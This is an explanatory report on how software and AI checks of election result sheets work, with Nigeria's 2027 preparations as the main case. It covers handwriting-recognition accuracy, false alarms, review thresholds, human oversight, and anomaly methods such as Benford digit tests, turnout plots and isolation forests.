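# AI checks on election results under human oversight: what the rules require and how well the systems are audited

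## What is an AI check on election results, and what does human oversight of it mean?

An automated check on election results is software that tests the figures from polling stations and reports the ones that may be wrong. An electoral commission, the public body that runs elections, can use such software to read photographed result sheets, check the arithmetic on them, or find places whose figures look unusual. Some commissions call this artificial intelligence and promise that a person will make every decision. Nigeria's commission did both in October 2026, three months before a presidential election. Nigerian law also sets out each step in handling a result, so the country is a convenient example.

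### From the count to the declaration

The European Union's *Practical Core Team Guidelines for Observing the Use of ICTs in Elections* (2025) call this part of an election results management. The authority counts, tabulates and adds up the votes, then announces the outcome. *Cybersecurity of Election Results Management Systems* (McDermott, Prochko and Chaudhary, 2022) describes how fraud shifted from one stage of this process to another. Counting at polling stations was a defence against governments that took ballot boxes to remote centres and counted the votes out of sight. Manipulators then targeted the paper forms on their way from the polling station to the district office. Commissions responded by using tamper-evident envelopes, giving copies of the form to party agents and observers, and posting another copy on the polling station wall. Most countries now use a mix of paper and electronic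 records.

Nigeria's rules are in the National Assembly's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026), which President Bola Tinubu signed on 18 February 2026, according to *The Electoral Act 2026*, a legal analysis by OAL. Before each person votes, the presiding officer, who runs the polling station (a "polling unit" in Nigeria), verifies them with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a device that checks fingerprints and faces. If a unit reports more votes than accredited voters, the presiding officer must cancel the result there. *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a factsheet by the Nigerian policy group PLAC, lists this dependence on the accreditation figure as the first weak point, since a wrong or falsified figure makes every later comparison unreliable.

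After the poll closes, the presiding officer counts the ballots, writes each candidate's votes on the result sheet, Form EC8A, signs and stamps it, and announces the result on the spot. Party agents countersign if present, though their absence does not invalidate the sheet. A candidate or agent may demand one recount. The officer can make honest mistakes at this stage, such as miscounting, adding wrongly, or writing two parties' scores on each other's lines. A dishonest officer can also invent figures.

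An agent's copy of the sheet is valuable because the commission's own staff do not hold it and cannot alter it. The previous law, from 2022, required the presiding officer to give copies to the party agents and the police, as the Supreme Court explained in a passage reproduced in PLAC's *Section 60*. Officials could use those copies for verification or collation when results had not been transmitted electronically, according to LawPavilion's *A Legal Analysis of Nigeria Electoral Reform Amendment Bill 2026*. Section 71 of the National Assembly's new Act provides for agents' copies from the ward level upwards, but section 60, which covers the polling unit, has no such clause and leaves the matter to the commission's guidelines.

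The presiding officer next transmits the signed sheet to the Result Viewing Portal (IReV) of the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), where anyone can view it. The portal shows scanned sheets but does not count or collate, as INEC's technology director explained in Premium Times' *INEC defends use, success of BVAS, IReV*. A photograph may be blurred or show the wrong paper. If the network fails, the paper sheet remains the primary source for collation. The difficulty with this exception, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Electoral Act 2026*, is that an officer who claims a communication failure has no statutory duty to document it. It can therefore be hard to tell afterwards whether the outage was real.

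Meanwhile, the paper result sheet travels under guard to a collation centre, and agents may go with it. It can arrive late, altered or not at all. Collation means adding result sheets together by ward, then local government area, then state and, for the presidency, the whole country. Before announcing a total, the collation officer must confirm that the accreditation figures and the votes agree with those that came directly from the polling units. If someone disputes a figure, the officer checks the original sheet, the accreditation device and the transmitted data, and collates again if the figure is wrong.

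The best-known Nigerian failure at this stage occurred in Obio/Akpor, a local government area in Rivers State, in the 2023 presidential election. The commission declared 80,239 votes for Bola Tinubu and 3,829 for Peter Obi. Premium Times reporters spent weeks reading the uploaded sheets from 1,116 of the area's 1,211 polling units and counted 17,158 votes for Tinubu's party and 73,311 for Obi's, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) recounts. Some sheets also showed apparent alterations. The area's declared result helped to turn the whole state from Obi to Tinubu. Even a good check on individual sheets would have missed most of the problem, because the declared total did not match the sheets.

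After a returning officer declares the winner, the commission has seven days to review the declaration, but only if the officer made it under duress or knowingly and wilfully broke the collation procedure. An honest addition error meets neither condition, so it has to be caught before the declaration or challenged in court.

### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is a fixed rule. Take an invented polling unit with 412 accredited voters. Its sheet gives three parties 210, 150 and 40 votes, and records 400 valid votes and 8 rejected ones. Two rules apply:

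- the party scores must add up to the valid votes (210 + 150 + 40 = 400);
- the votes cast must not exceed the accredited voters (400 + 8 = 408, which is below 412).

Nigeria's new electronic result sheet, Form eEC8A, applies rules like these before an official can upload a result, according to *2027* (Akinwale and Omoh-Asun, 2026).

Rule-based checks work on numbers, but most result sheets are photographs of handwriting, so software must first read the figures from the photographs. allAfrica reports that two civic technology firms, Mundx Analytics and Dataphyte, did this with the sheets on the commission's portal in the 2026 Nigerian state elections. Mundx's software identifies the polling unit, reads the form, runs validation checks, flags abnormalities and adds up the results. Machine reading can also introduce errors, since the software may misread a sheet on which every figure is right.

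Anomaly detection compares a result with other results or with a forecast. If the invented unit has 420 registered voters, its turnout is 97 per cent. If neighbouring units report 30 per cent, a statistical method will flag it, even though its arithmetic is correct. *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (Juneja, 2024), a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, describes two approaches. Some models predict turnout or results before the election, for comparison with the real figures. Clustering methods group similar polling stations and identify those that fit no group. A flag gives officials a reason to look at a place but does not show what happened there. Juneja notes that commissions rarely have past results with every fraud correctly labelled, so it is hard even to measure how often such flags are right.

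Juneja uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and takes it to cover methods as old as linear regression. Software that reads handwriting qualifies easily, since it has learned from examples what a 7 looks like. On this broad reading, anomaly detection also qualifies, even when the method is a simple regression. The addition check does not qualify, because a person wrote the whole rule in advance and the software infers nothing.

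Commissions still call all three checks "AI", understandably, because the definition is wide and a single product often combines them, as Mundx's does. Nigerian election officials also already used the term loosely. In *Tackling Nigeria's Electoral Challenges Utilising AI*, Okoye (2024), a former national commissioner, counted the devices that enrol and accredit voters as part of a "gradual infusion" of AI. Vanguard's *AI must strengthen, not replace, INEC* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, told a conference in Ottawa in September 2026 about an "intelligent Results Management process" that helps to identify discrepancies. That description could apply to either a neural network or simple addition.

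Whether a check is called AI matters because the promise of human oversight is tied to that label. The promise might not cover an arithmetic rule that stops an upload, even though such a rule has more power over a result than a neural network that only flags results for a second look.

### Two senses of "audit"

On 6 October 2026 Amupitan announced that the commission had integrated "automated AI auditing tools" into its verification of results, under mandatory human oversight, according to Pulse Nigeria's *INEC deploys AI to verify 2027 election results and detect discrepancies* (2026). These tools audit the result sheets. Eight days later he said that any AI tool the commission deploys must itself first undergo rigorous audits for explainability, fairness and security, as Ajayi (2026) reports in *2027*.

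"Automated check" is the clearer name for what the software does to results, and "tool audit" for an examination of the software and its use by someone who neither built nor runs it. A commission's own testing before an election, however careful, is therefore not a tool audit. A commission can run automated checks on every sheet in the country without any tool audit having taken place, but a listener who hears that "AI auditing" is in place could easily assume that the software itself has been audited.

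### How much the person decides

"Human oversight" has just as wide a range of meanings. In its fullest form, a person decides every case. INEC's *Electronic Transmission Collation Of Result* (2023) describes such a procedure, in which the collation officer compares the hand-delivered result with the copy on the portal and with the number of accredited voters. Software may show the records side by side, but the officer looks at all of them.

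Under a lighter arrangement, people decide only the cases that the software flags. Nigeria's commission has used human adjudicators this way on its voter register, which software searches for duplicate and otherwise invalid registrations. Of 268,000 records that went to further adjudication in 2026, the commission removed 217,722 and kept 50,278, according to Biometric Update's *Suspected AI-generated photos, duplicates trigger Nigeria biometric election cleanup* (2026). If the adjudicators judged correctly, almost one in five of these records was valid. The figures don't show how many invalid records were never flagged.

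The work of reviewing result sheets depends on how many the software flags. According to allAfrica, Mundx's system flagged 1,864 of the 3,754 polling units it covered in Osun State and 1,016 of 2,390 in Ekiti, for reasons such as blurred or mutilated sheets. Nigeria has about 180,000 polling units, so a national election would produce between 75,000 and 90,000 flags at those rates. This is a rough projection from one firm's software, and the commission's may flag sheets at a quite different rate. But with that many flags, a commission would be tempted to have people check only the flagged sheets, or to raise the threshold for a flag. Reviewers may also stop checking sheets the software hasn't flagged, which is a form of what psychologists call automation bias.

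In the lightest form of human oversight, the process runs by itself and a person supervises. The software might read the result sheets, add them up and publish running totals while an official watches a screen and can halt everything. Ajayi reports Amupitan's policy that the commission will never fully automate a critical decision such as result collation. That policy rules out a process with nobody in charge but leaves open whether anyone looks at each sheet.

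Four terms describe what can go wrong, and what people can do about it. The invented polling unit will serve for most of them.

A **false alarm** occurs when the software flags a correct sheet, for example because it reads the third party's 40 votes as 10 and the scores add up to 370 instead of 400. In HeadTopics' *Atiku Demands Independent Audit of INEC AI System Ahead of 2027 Elections* (2026), Atiku Abubakar, a former vice president and an opposition candidate for the presidency in 2027, warned that poor light, unfamiliar handwriting or worn paper could hold back a valid result in this way.

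**Fixed rules can miss an error.** If the presiding officer writes the 210 and the 150 on the wrong lines, the first party loses 60 votes and the second gains them. Every sum is still correct, so no fixed rule flags the error. Fraud can go undetected in the same way. Atiku's party argued in the Nigerian Tribune's *ADC raises concern over metadata on INEC's mock result sheets* that comparing two figures is useless if someone can change both. The party has an interest in the matter, but its logic holds.

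In an **override**, an official opens the photograph that triggered the false alarm, sees a 4 where the software read a 1, and sends the result on despite the flag.

In a **hard block**, the software stops the result until the flag clears, and no official can override it. Nigeria's electronic result sheet appears to work this way. Victoria Eta-Messi, the commission's director of voter education, said that it "will block you if your entries are not correct", in allAfrica's November 2026 report *Nigeria*. As she described it, officials must correct wrong entries before they can upload them.

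Whether a hard block is a good idea depends on the rule behind it. When votes exceed accredited voters, the law already requires the presiding officer to cancel the result, so the block removes little discretion. If a sheet that every agent has signed contains an addition error, the Act does not cancel the result, but the block would keep it off the public portal until someone changed a number.

Overrides are risky because the person with the power to override may be the person the check is meant to catch. Eta-Messi gave "mischievous attempts by poll officials" as a reason for the electronic sheet. Biometric Update reports that the commission implicated 54 of its own personnel in voter register irregularities, and that some registration officers had used their authorised logins to enter false photographs. PLAC raises the less sinister concern that collation officers in different places may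 apply the same standard unevenly. An official can use an override to accept a valid result that the software wrongly flagged, or a false one that it rightly flagged. Someone reading the final total could not tell which had happened without a record of the flag, the decision and the reason for it.

So the promise of human oversight leaves open what a commission must do, for which sheets, and what authority the reviewer has. It also leaves open how a voter, a party or a court could find out whether the commission had complied.

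## How does software check a result sheet, and how often is it wrong?

An automated check on a photographed result sheet can have six steps: testing the image, matching the form to its polling station, finding the boxes, reading the handwritten digits, comparing that reading with figures an official has typed, and applying arithmetic rules. A commission can leave some out. On Nigeria's new electronic result sheet, for instance, officials enter the figures, so software can test the arithmetic without reading handwriting. But a person or software must still read the photograph to confirm that the entries match the paper.

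### From the photograph to the figures

The image test checks for blur, glare, poor light and missing corners. It is most useful at the polling station, where the officer still has the sheet and can photograph it again. A second photograph won't help if the paper is torn or smudged, and the test can't detect whether the result written on the sheet is false.

The software then reads the polling station's code and looks it up in the commission's list. This finds codes that do not exist, stations with two different sheets and stations with none. Images go missing even in careful systems. In a tool audit of Australia's 2025 Senate count, the accounting firm EY compared 11,408 ballot papers with their electronic records and found three with no scanned image, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance* (2025). A test that only examines images could not have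 detected those three.

If the software matches a sheet to the wrong station, it compares the figures with the wrong number of registered voters and credits the result to the wrong place, even if it read every figure correctly. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a similar mistake on accuracy with scanned medical forms. Their system first sorted each page by type and then extracted the handwritten scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 91.4 per cent of the scores right when the researchers supplied the type, and 88.0 per cent when it had to identify the type itself. Matching a sheet to its station also does not catch a false sheet that carries the right code.

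Next the software has to find the boxes. Older systems detect each mark and classify it. Newer ones often use a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, which can turn a whole page into a list of figures. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, Grabowski (2026) tested both on university exams in which students wrote single capital letters in a row of boxes. When one student wrote a letter above its box, the older software shifted every later answer by a column. On a result sheet, a shift like that would give one party the votes of the party listed next to it. If the shift pushes a score off the form, the total no longer adds up and an arithmetic rule will flag the sheet. The rule won't catch two scores that swap places, because the total stays the same.

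Digit-reading software can flag a mark that is hard to read, but it can't detect that a clearly written number is wrong. It also makes errors of its own, some easier to spot than others. Grabowski looked at 229 answers that the older software got wrong and a vision-language model got right. The older software had returned no letter in 92 cases and the wrong letter in 137. A missing character is easy to flag, but someone has to compare a wrong one with something else to notice the error.

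Software can also look for signs of alteration. Warner, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight?*, trained neural networks on hand-labelled result forms from Kenya's 2013 presidential election. The network that detected edited results was accurate, making about five errors per hundred forms. But a commission that flagged every edit would have flagged about 32 per cent of the forms, and an edit may only be an officer correcting a number written on the wrong line.

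The same study's scores for rarer faults are less informative than they appear. The network that checks for unsigned forms scored 0.997 out of 1, but fewer than one per cent of the 500 test forms lacked the presiding officer's signature. If the score had been based only on those three or four forms, a single mistake would have lowered it to below 0.9. The published score therefore seems to reflect mostly how well the network recognised signed forms.

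### Comparing and adding up

The comparison step checks the figures an official types from the sheet against those the software reads from the photograph, and flags any difference. This finds typing errors, such as 210 entered as 201, and deliberate changes made during typing. It also produces a false alarm whenever the software misreads a correct sheet, and the difference alone doesn't show which figure is wrong. If the sheet itself contains an error and the official copies it accurately, the two versions match and the comparison doesn't detect the error.

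The two versions also have to be independent. In one experiment, Grabowski ran five vision-language models on the exams twice, once with the page alone and once with the expected answers in the prompt. With the expected answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked fewer correct answers as wrong (27 instead of 144), but it also passed 80 of about 750 wrong answers, up from 5. xAI's Grok-4.3 passed 193, up from 1. Grabowski accepts some of this in an exam, where undeserved credit does little harm, and prefers a Google model that passed only 11. An election check, however, is meant to find wrong figures, and software that has the typed figures before it reads the photograph will tend to agree with them even when they are wrong.

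Australia avoids this problem by having a second operator type in every preference on a Senate ballot paper without seeing the earlier data. The system then compares the two sets of data, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Central Senate Scrutiny*.

Software can apply the arithmetic rules using only the figures. The invented polling unit from the previous section passed two of these rules. Its party scores of 210, 150 and 40 add up to the 400 valid votes, and its 408 votes, including 8 rejected ones, do not exceed its 412 accredited voters. Under a third rule, accredited voters must not exceed registered voters. The unit passes this too, since it has 420 registered voters.

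A change to any one party's score breaks the sum rule unless a second change cancels it, as when 210 becomes 240 and 150 becomes 120. The other two rules only set upper limits, so a wrong number can pass if it stays within them. Any misreading of the last digit of 412 passes, because every number from 410 to 419 lies between the 408 votes cast and the 420 registered voters. The 8 rejected votes could also become 3 without breaking a rule.

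Inconsistent totals are also weak evidence of wrongdoing. Challú, Seira and Simpser, cited by Warner and colleagues, found inconsistent tallies on around 40 per cent of the forms in three Mexican elections, but no evidence that they favoured a particular party. Polling workers' education, their workload and the difficulty of the sums predicted where the mistakes occurred. Arithmetic rules help catch such mistakes early, but many of the errors they flag will come from workers who are tired or struggle with addition.

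Now suppose the presiding officer moves 140 votes from the first party to the second. The sheet gives 70, 290 and 40, which still add up to 400. The officer writes the numbers clearly, photographs the sheet in good light and types in the same figures. The code is right, the software reads every digit correctly, its reading matches the typed entries, and all three rules hold, so the sheet passes every step. The checks test whether a sheet is legible and consistent, and a careful falsifier can produce a false sheet that meets both conditions. Exposing the fraud would take another record of the count, such as an honest agent's copy or the ballots.

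### How accurately software reads handwriting

Handwriting recognition can be very accurate on clean, separate digits but much less accurate on real result forms. Hamid (2026), in *Arsitektur Hibrida Convolutional Neural Network dan Vision Transformer*, scored 99.988 per cent on clean, separate digits with a system meant for Indonesian result forms, but performance fell when he applied a model trained on controlled data to the real forms. Radithya (2025), in *Exploring Test Time Adaptation On The Indonesian Presidential 2024 Election Dataset*, took small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and adapted them to real result forms. The best accuracies were 74 and 79 per cent, depending on the method. This undergraduate thesis used an old and simple type of network, so its results are weak evidence about the best current software.

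Recent vision-language models are much better, though most of the published tests use medical forms or exams rather than result sheets. Grabowski's test on exams is perhaps the closest in form to a result sheet, with 3,141 single characters in boxes. The best accuracy was 97.8 per cent, or 98.4 per cent when the prompt included the expected answers. Letters are harder to read than digits in one respect, because there are 26 of them, but the exams were scanned and all came from one university.

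Hsu and colleagues also used scans. On ratings of children's behaviour, GPT-5.4-mini extracted 97.5 per cent of the scores correctly, compared with 67 per cent for a conventional text-recognition program, even with a language model interpreting its output. On cognitive tests, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy ranged from 97.5 per cent for one common form to 91.1 per cent for another, and was lower still for a page on which patients draw a clock. The researchers attributed 35 per cent of its 260 errors on the cognitive tests to misreading a number and 14 per cent to reporting numbers that were not on the page.

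*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) used harder material: 49 maternity records from South African clinics, where busy staff write notes and dates wherever there is space. The best models got about 85 per cent of all fields right, but that figure includes empty boxes, which are easy. On dates and numbers, GPT 5.4 scored 89 per cent with the empty boxes included and 39 per cent without them. The best score without them was 77 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A result sheet with many small parties may also have a lot of blanks, so a commission should ask whether a supplier's accuracy figure counts them.

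The models in that study also entered something for at least 6 per cent of empty boxes. When a field was illegible, they did not signal doubt, but left it blank, returned the nearest plausible value or made one up. Vision-language models use the surrounding text to work out unclear characters, which is normally a strength but could be a weakness on a result sheet. A model might read an unclear 10 as 40 because 40 makes the total come out right, and so hide the addition error that the check was supposed to find.

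Most of these tests use scans, but polling officials usually have a phone. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models, including releases up to September 2026, on 1,475 pages made for the study. Each page had three versions: a clean image, one with simulated damage, and one that had been through real capture or sharing, such as a phone photograph of a print or a photocopy. Simulated damage lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, and real capture lowered them by 11.6. A supplier who tests on artificially damaged images could therefore badly underestimate the effect of real capture.

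The ranking changed too. TeleOCR, the best model on clean pages, lost 18 points on the real captures, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 4 and rose from sixth place to first. A commission that tested software only on clean pages would have picked the wrong model. The pages were generated documents with formulas and tables, so the losses may differ for handwritten numbers, and results could well be worse on a creased form in dim light.

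Software is still mediocre at reading difficult handwriting. The best of 18 models scored 71.85 per cent on *WildHandBench* (2026), a test that mixes handwritten text, tables and formulas. Numbers in printed boxes are easier to read, and software trained on one particular form can do better still. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a small open model trained on 2,998 documents of the relevant kind scored 0.985 out of 1 at extracting fields, against 0.93 for GPT-5 without such training.

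In the same study, GPT-5 scored 0.93 on individual fields but got every field right on only about 42 per cent of the 750 test documents. The second figure matters more for elections, because one wrong number is enough to make a result sheet wrong. Accuracy per field or per digit can therefore sound far better than accuracy per sheet.

### A worked example

In the illustrative calculation below, only the number of sheets is real, and the error rates are assumed. Nigeria has 176,846 polling units, each with one sheet for the presidential election.

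Suppose that each sheet has 20 digits and that the software reads each digit with 99.5 per cent accuracy. If errors are independent, the chance of reading a whole sheet correctly is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.995^20 = 0.905

So about 9.5 per cent of sheets contain a misreading. Suppose also that 1 per cent of the sheets, about 1,770, are actually wrong, and that the software flags 90 per cent of those, or about 1,600. The software also misreads and flags 9.5 per cent of the roughly 175,000 correct sheets, which gives about 16,700 false alarms. Reviewers then have about 18,300 flags to check, and roughly 9 per cent of them mark sheets that are actually wrong.

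The result is much better if the calculation uses 99.9 per cent accuracy. The table also includes 97.8 per cent, the highest accuracy Grabowski obtained on single letters without the expected answers.

| Accuracy per digit | Sheets with a misreading | False alarms | Wrong sheets flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 36% | 62,900 | 1,600 | 64,500 | 2.5% |
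| 99.5% | 9.5% | 16,700 | 1,600 | 18,300 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 3,500 | 1,600 | 5,100 | 31% |

Even at 99.9 per cent, about two flags in three are false alarms, because wrong sheets are rare. When 99 sheets in 100 are correct, a small error rate on those sheets produces more false alarms than correct flags. The software also misses about 180 wrong sheets in each of the three rows, because the calculation holds the detection rate at 90 per cent.

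Several of the assumptions are questionable. Real errors cluster, since one bad photograph can cause several misreadings on the same sheet. At 99.5 per cent accuracy the software misreads about 17,700 digits nationally, and if these came ten to a sheet, they would affect only 1 per cent of sheets instead of 9.5 per cent. A longer form would raise the share of sheets affected, to 26 per cent if it had 60 digits and errors were independent. The calculation also assumes that every misreading is flagged. That is about right if the software compares its reading with typed figures, but arithmetic rules alone would miss some misreadings, as the accreditation figure of 412 showed.

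The assumption that 1 per cent of sheets are wrong matters most. If Nigerian officials made addition errors as often as Mexican ones, 40 per cent of the sheets would be wrong. At 99.5 per cent accuracy, the software would raise about 74,000 flags, 86 per cent of them for real errors. Reviewers would be overwhelmed by genuine mistakes, most of them probably innocent. Mundx flagged sheets at similarly high rates in Ekiti (43 per cent) and Osun (50 per cent).

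Error rates are low in Australia, where people do much of the work. EY's tool audit estimated that 0.44 per cent of Senate ballot papers had electronic data that did not match the paper, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.58 per cent. This estimate measures the errors left after 16.4 million ballot papers went through scanning, human checking and a second round of typing, so the software alone would probably have a much higher error rate.

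### Setting the threshold

A digit reader can give each reading a confidence score, and the commission chooses the score below which the software raises a flag. A higher threshold produces more false alarms but fewer missed errors. In the worked example, suppose the commission lowers the threshold until false alarms fall by half, to about 8,350, and the software now flags only 70 per cent of the wrong sheets. Reviewers get about 9,600 flags instead of 18,300, but the software misses about 530 wrong sheets instead of 180. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, which takes better photographs, better software or a second source of information.

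A second model is one such source. Hsu and colleagues had two models read each page of the cognitive tests separately, accepted the scores if the models agreed on all of them, and would have sent the other pages to a person. The models agreed on 64 per cent of pages, and 97.5 per cent of the scores on those pages were correct. The researchers compared this with 88 per cent for the best single model, but that model read every page, including the difficult ones on which the two disagreed, so some of the improvement comes from leaving those pages to people. On the more complicated of the two main forms, the models agreed on only 37 per cent of pages.

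Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Robot Rainfall Rescue*, a project to transcribe historical British weather records, used three small vision-language models and accepted a number when at least two agreed. After training on 1,000 sheets, each model alone got about 95 per cent of the numbers right. Together they got about 98 per cent, slightly above the 97 per cent expected of human volunteers. In about 1 per cent of cases, two models agreed on the same wrong number, an error that no threshold based on disagreement would flag. Before training, this happened in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, so models from different companies share some mistakes.

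A threshold can also be a tolerance, such as ignoring any difference of four votes or fewer between the typed figure and the software's reading. This would remove many trivial flags, but an official who knew about it could add four votes undetected. Four votes at each of Nigeria's polling units would total more than 707,000.

The right threshold depends on what a flag does. If a flag sends the sheet to a reviewer while the result proceeds, a false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time. If a flag blocks the result, a false alarm stops a valid result from going forward. A commission would then have good reason to loosen the threshold, which would make the software miss more errors.

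### Why error rates differ between places

A national accuracy figure can hide large local differences. People write digits differently. An expert witness in Indonesia's election dispute gave the example of a 4 with an open or closed top, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024). Some pairs of digits are easier to confuse than others. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) gives 1 and 7 as an example and notes that most research does not publish which digits its software confuses. In Indonesia's 2024 election, software read some 3s as 8s and some 2s as 7s, a commission member said, according to Antara's *kpu klaim salah input sirekap karena kesalahan manusia dan sistem*. Software trained on one country's handwriting may do worse in another. Grabowski's older software struggled with European letter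 shapes that were missing from its training data.

The forms also vary by area. Warner and colleagues report that in Kenya, 33 per cent of forms had edited results in areas that strongly supported the government, compared with 29 per cent in opposition strongholds. That gap is small, but it is far larger in their statistical model, which adjusts for poverty, literacy and other local conditions. Overwritten numbers are harder to read, so places with more corrections are likely to have more misreadings. Phones, light and paper may also differ between these areas, since all three tend to be worse in poorer places.

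Estimated error rates differed between states even in Australia's centralised process. EY found one mismatch in 1,532 sampled ballot papers in Queensland and 11 in 1,781 in New South Wales, or estimated error rates of 0.07 and 0.62 per cent. The confidence intervals only just overlap, but with so few errors the difference could still be partly due to chance. EY found no sign of systematic bias, political or otherwise.

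Small differences in how accurately software reads digits can cause large differences in how many result sheets it wrongly flags. Suppose two regions each have 10,000 correct sheets with 20 digits per sheet. In the first, with good phones and tidy forms, the software reads 99.9 per cent of digits correctly and produces about 200 false alarms. In the second, it reads 99 per cent correctly and produces about 1,800. If the regions support different parties, one party's results will wait for review nine times as often as the other's, and its supporters may reasonably suspect bias even though the software has no information about who they voted for. A commission could detect the problem by publishing false alarms and missed errors by region. To count missed errors, people would have to check a random sample of the sheets that the software did not flag.

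## Can anomaly detection tell fraud from honest irregularity?

The falsified sheet in the previous section, on which the presiding officer moved 140 votes from one party to another, passed every check because its figures agreed with each other. Anomaly detection could still flag it by comparing it with other sheets, for instance if the party that lost the votes wins most of the ward but gets only 70 votes out of 400 on this sheet. But an honest count could show the same result if, say, a popular local politician had changed sides. Each method assumes something about what honest results look like, and honest results often break the assumption.

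### Digit tests

Digit tests look for traces of invented numbers. Under Benford's law, small leading digits are more common than large ones in many collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log10(1 + 1/d), which gives about 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. *Election Forensics* (2018) explains that some researchers apply this to election results, while others strongly prefer the second digit. To get the expected share for a second digit d, one adds up the nine possible first digits, k:

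P(d) = Σ log10(1 + 1/(10k + d)), for k = 1 to 9

| Second digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The chi-square statistic measures how far the real counts depart from these shares:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is the number of vote counts with a given second digit, E is the number expected, and the sum runs over all ten digits. If the counts follow the law, χ² exceeds 16.9 only about 5 per cent of the time. *Bipartisanship breakdown, functional networks and forensic analysis* (2016) applied this test to each party's vote counts by municipality in Spain's 2015 and 2016 elections.

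A high χ² value is suspicious only if honest counts follow Benford's law, which they don't always do. Election commissions often make polling stations similar in size to avoid crowding. If one party's votes at 600 such stations are spread evenly between 180 and 239, the second digit is always 8, 9, 0, 1, 2 or 3, with 100 stations for each. χ² is then about 385, more than twenty times the threshold, even if there was no fraud.

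The number of units matters too, because χ² grows in proportion to the number of counts if the digit shares stay the same. A slight mismatch that gives a harmless χ² of 5 in 1,000 units gives 884 in Nigeria's 176,846. The test can also miss real fraud, for example when officials swap two parties' scores, which leaves the overall set of digits unchanged.

Benford's law does fit some election results. *Quick Anomaly Detection by the Newcomb–Benford Law* (2012) found a "remarkable fit" in American results from 2004, and recommended the second-digit test for quick detection of anomalies after applying it to Puerto Rico and Venezuela. But the political scientist Walter Mebane, a leading advocate of second-digit tests, examined their performance in the United States, Germany, Canada and Mexico. He concluded that the claim that deviations from Benford's law indicate fraud "generally fails", in a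 passage quoted in *Sociophysics in the mexican case* (2014). This is strong evidence against using the test as proof, because it comes from an advocate of the test. The claim persisted, and after the American election of 2020 Reuters published a fact check, cited in *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law* (2020), explaining that a deviation from the law does not prove fraud.

Last digits are perhaps a better test. Whether a party gets 231 votes or 238 is mostly chance, so each last digit should appear about 10 per cent of the time, while people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. Very small counts and rounding can also make the digits uneven. *How to Distinguish Human Error From Election Fraud* (Ahlbäck and Jablonski, 2025) reports that Beber and Scacco found uneven last digits in Nigerian results, along with suspiciously similar handwriting on different sheets. The handwriting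 makes the case for fabrication much stronger because it is physical evidence independent of the digits.

### Turnout and vote share

Ballot stuffing raises both a polling unit's turnout and the favoured party's share of the vote. Suppose a polling unit has 500 registered voters, of whom 250 vote, and a party gets 100 of their votes. Someone then adds 150 false ballots for that party. Turnout rises from 50 to 80 per cent and the party's share from 40 to 62.5 per cent.

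Analysts can look for this by plotting two figures for every station:

- turnout = votes cast / registered voters;
- party support = party's votes / registered voters.

If the party has 40 per cent of the vote everywhere, each extra ten points of turnout adds four points of support, so the slope is 0.4. In the stuffed unit, turnout and support both rose by 30 points, so the slope is 1. A slope above 1 looks more suspicious, because the party appears to gain more votes than there are extra voters, as would happen if officials had also given it votes cast for its opponents.

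The reasoning assumes that people in high-turnout places vote much like people elsewhere. Suppose every vote is honest, and a party gets 35 per cent of the vote in cities, where turnout is 30 per cent, and 80 per cent in villages, where turnout is 70 per cent. Its support among registered voters is 10.5 per cent in the cities and 56 per cent in the villages, so the slope is 45.5 divided by 40, or 1.14.

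Warner and colleagues report that in Kenya's 2013 presidential election, median turnout at polling stations was 88 per cent and the average gap between the top two candidates was 83 percentage points. Where whole districts vote heavily for one side, many honest stations will resemble those with stuffed ballot boxes. Errors in the voter register also distort turnout, since the names of dead voters lower it and missing names raise it. The officer who moved 140 votes between parties did not change turnout, so a search for inflated turnout would miss that fraud.

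### Isolation forests

An isolation forest looks for rows in a table that are easy to separate from the rest. The software picks a random column, such as votes cast, then splits the rows at a random value between that column's lowest and highest values. It repeats this until each row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A polling station with 3,000 voters among stations of about 500 is usually alone after a few splits, while an ordinary station needs many more.

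The software builds many such trees and averages the number of splits each row needed, its path length. The anomaly score is:

s = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the row's average path length and c is the length expected for a sample of n rows:

c = 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

With samples of 256 rows, c is about 10.2, so a row that needs 4 splits on average scores 0.76 and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The formula includes no measure of fraud. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proved that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points, but described its statistical properties as "little understood". Treating an isolated point as suspicious requires assuming that honest stations resemble each other, which may not hold for hospitals, prisons and very large polling stations.

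*A Machine Learning Framework for Electoral Anomaly Detection* (Mwadime, 2025), a master's dissertation at Strathmore University in Nairobi, applied the method to Israeli results from 1996 to 2015 as a first step towards using it in Kenya. The software used four columns: registered voters, votes cast, valid votes and invalid votes. It flagged 9,856 of 60,073 rows, or 16.41 per cent. Mwadime took the high rate as a sign of possible systemic irregularities and concluded that the model had successfully identified voter fraud.

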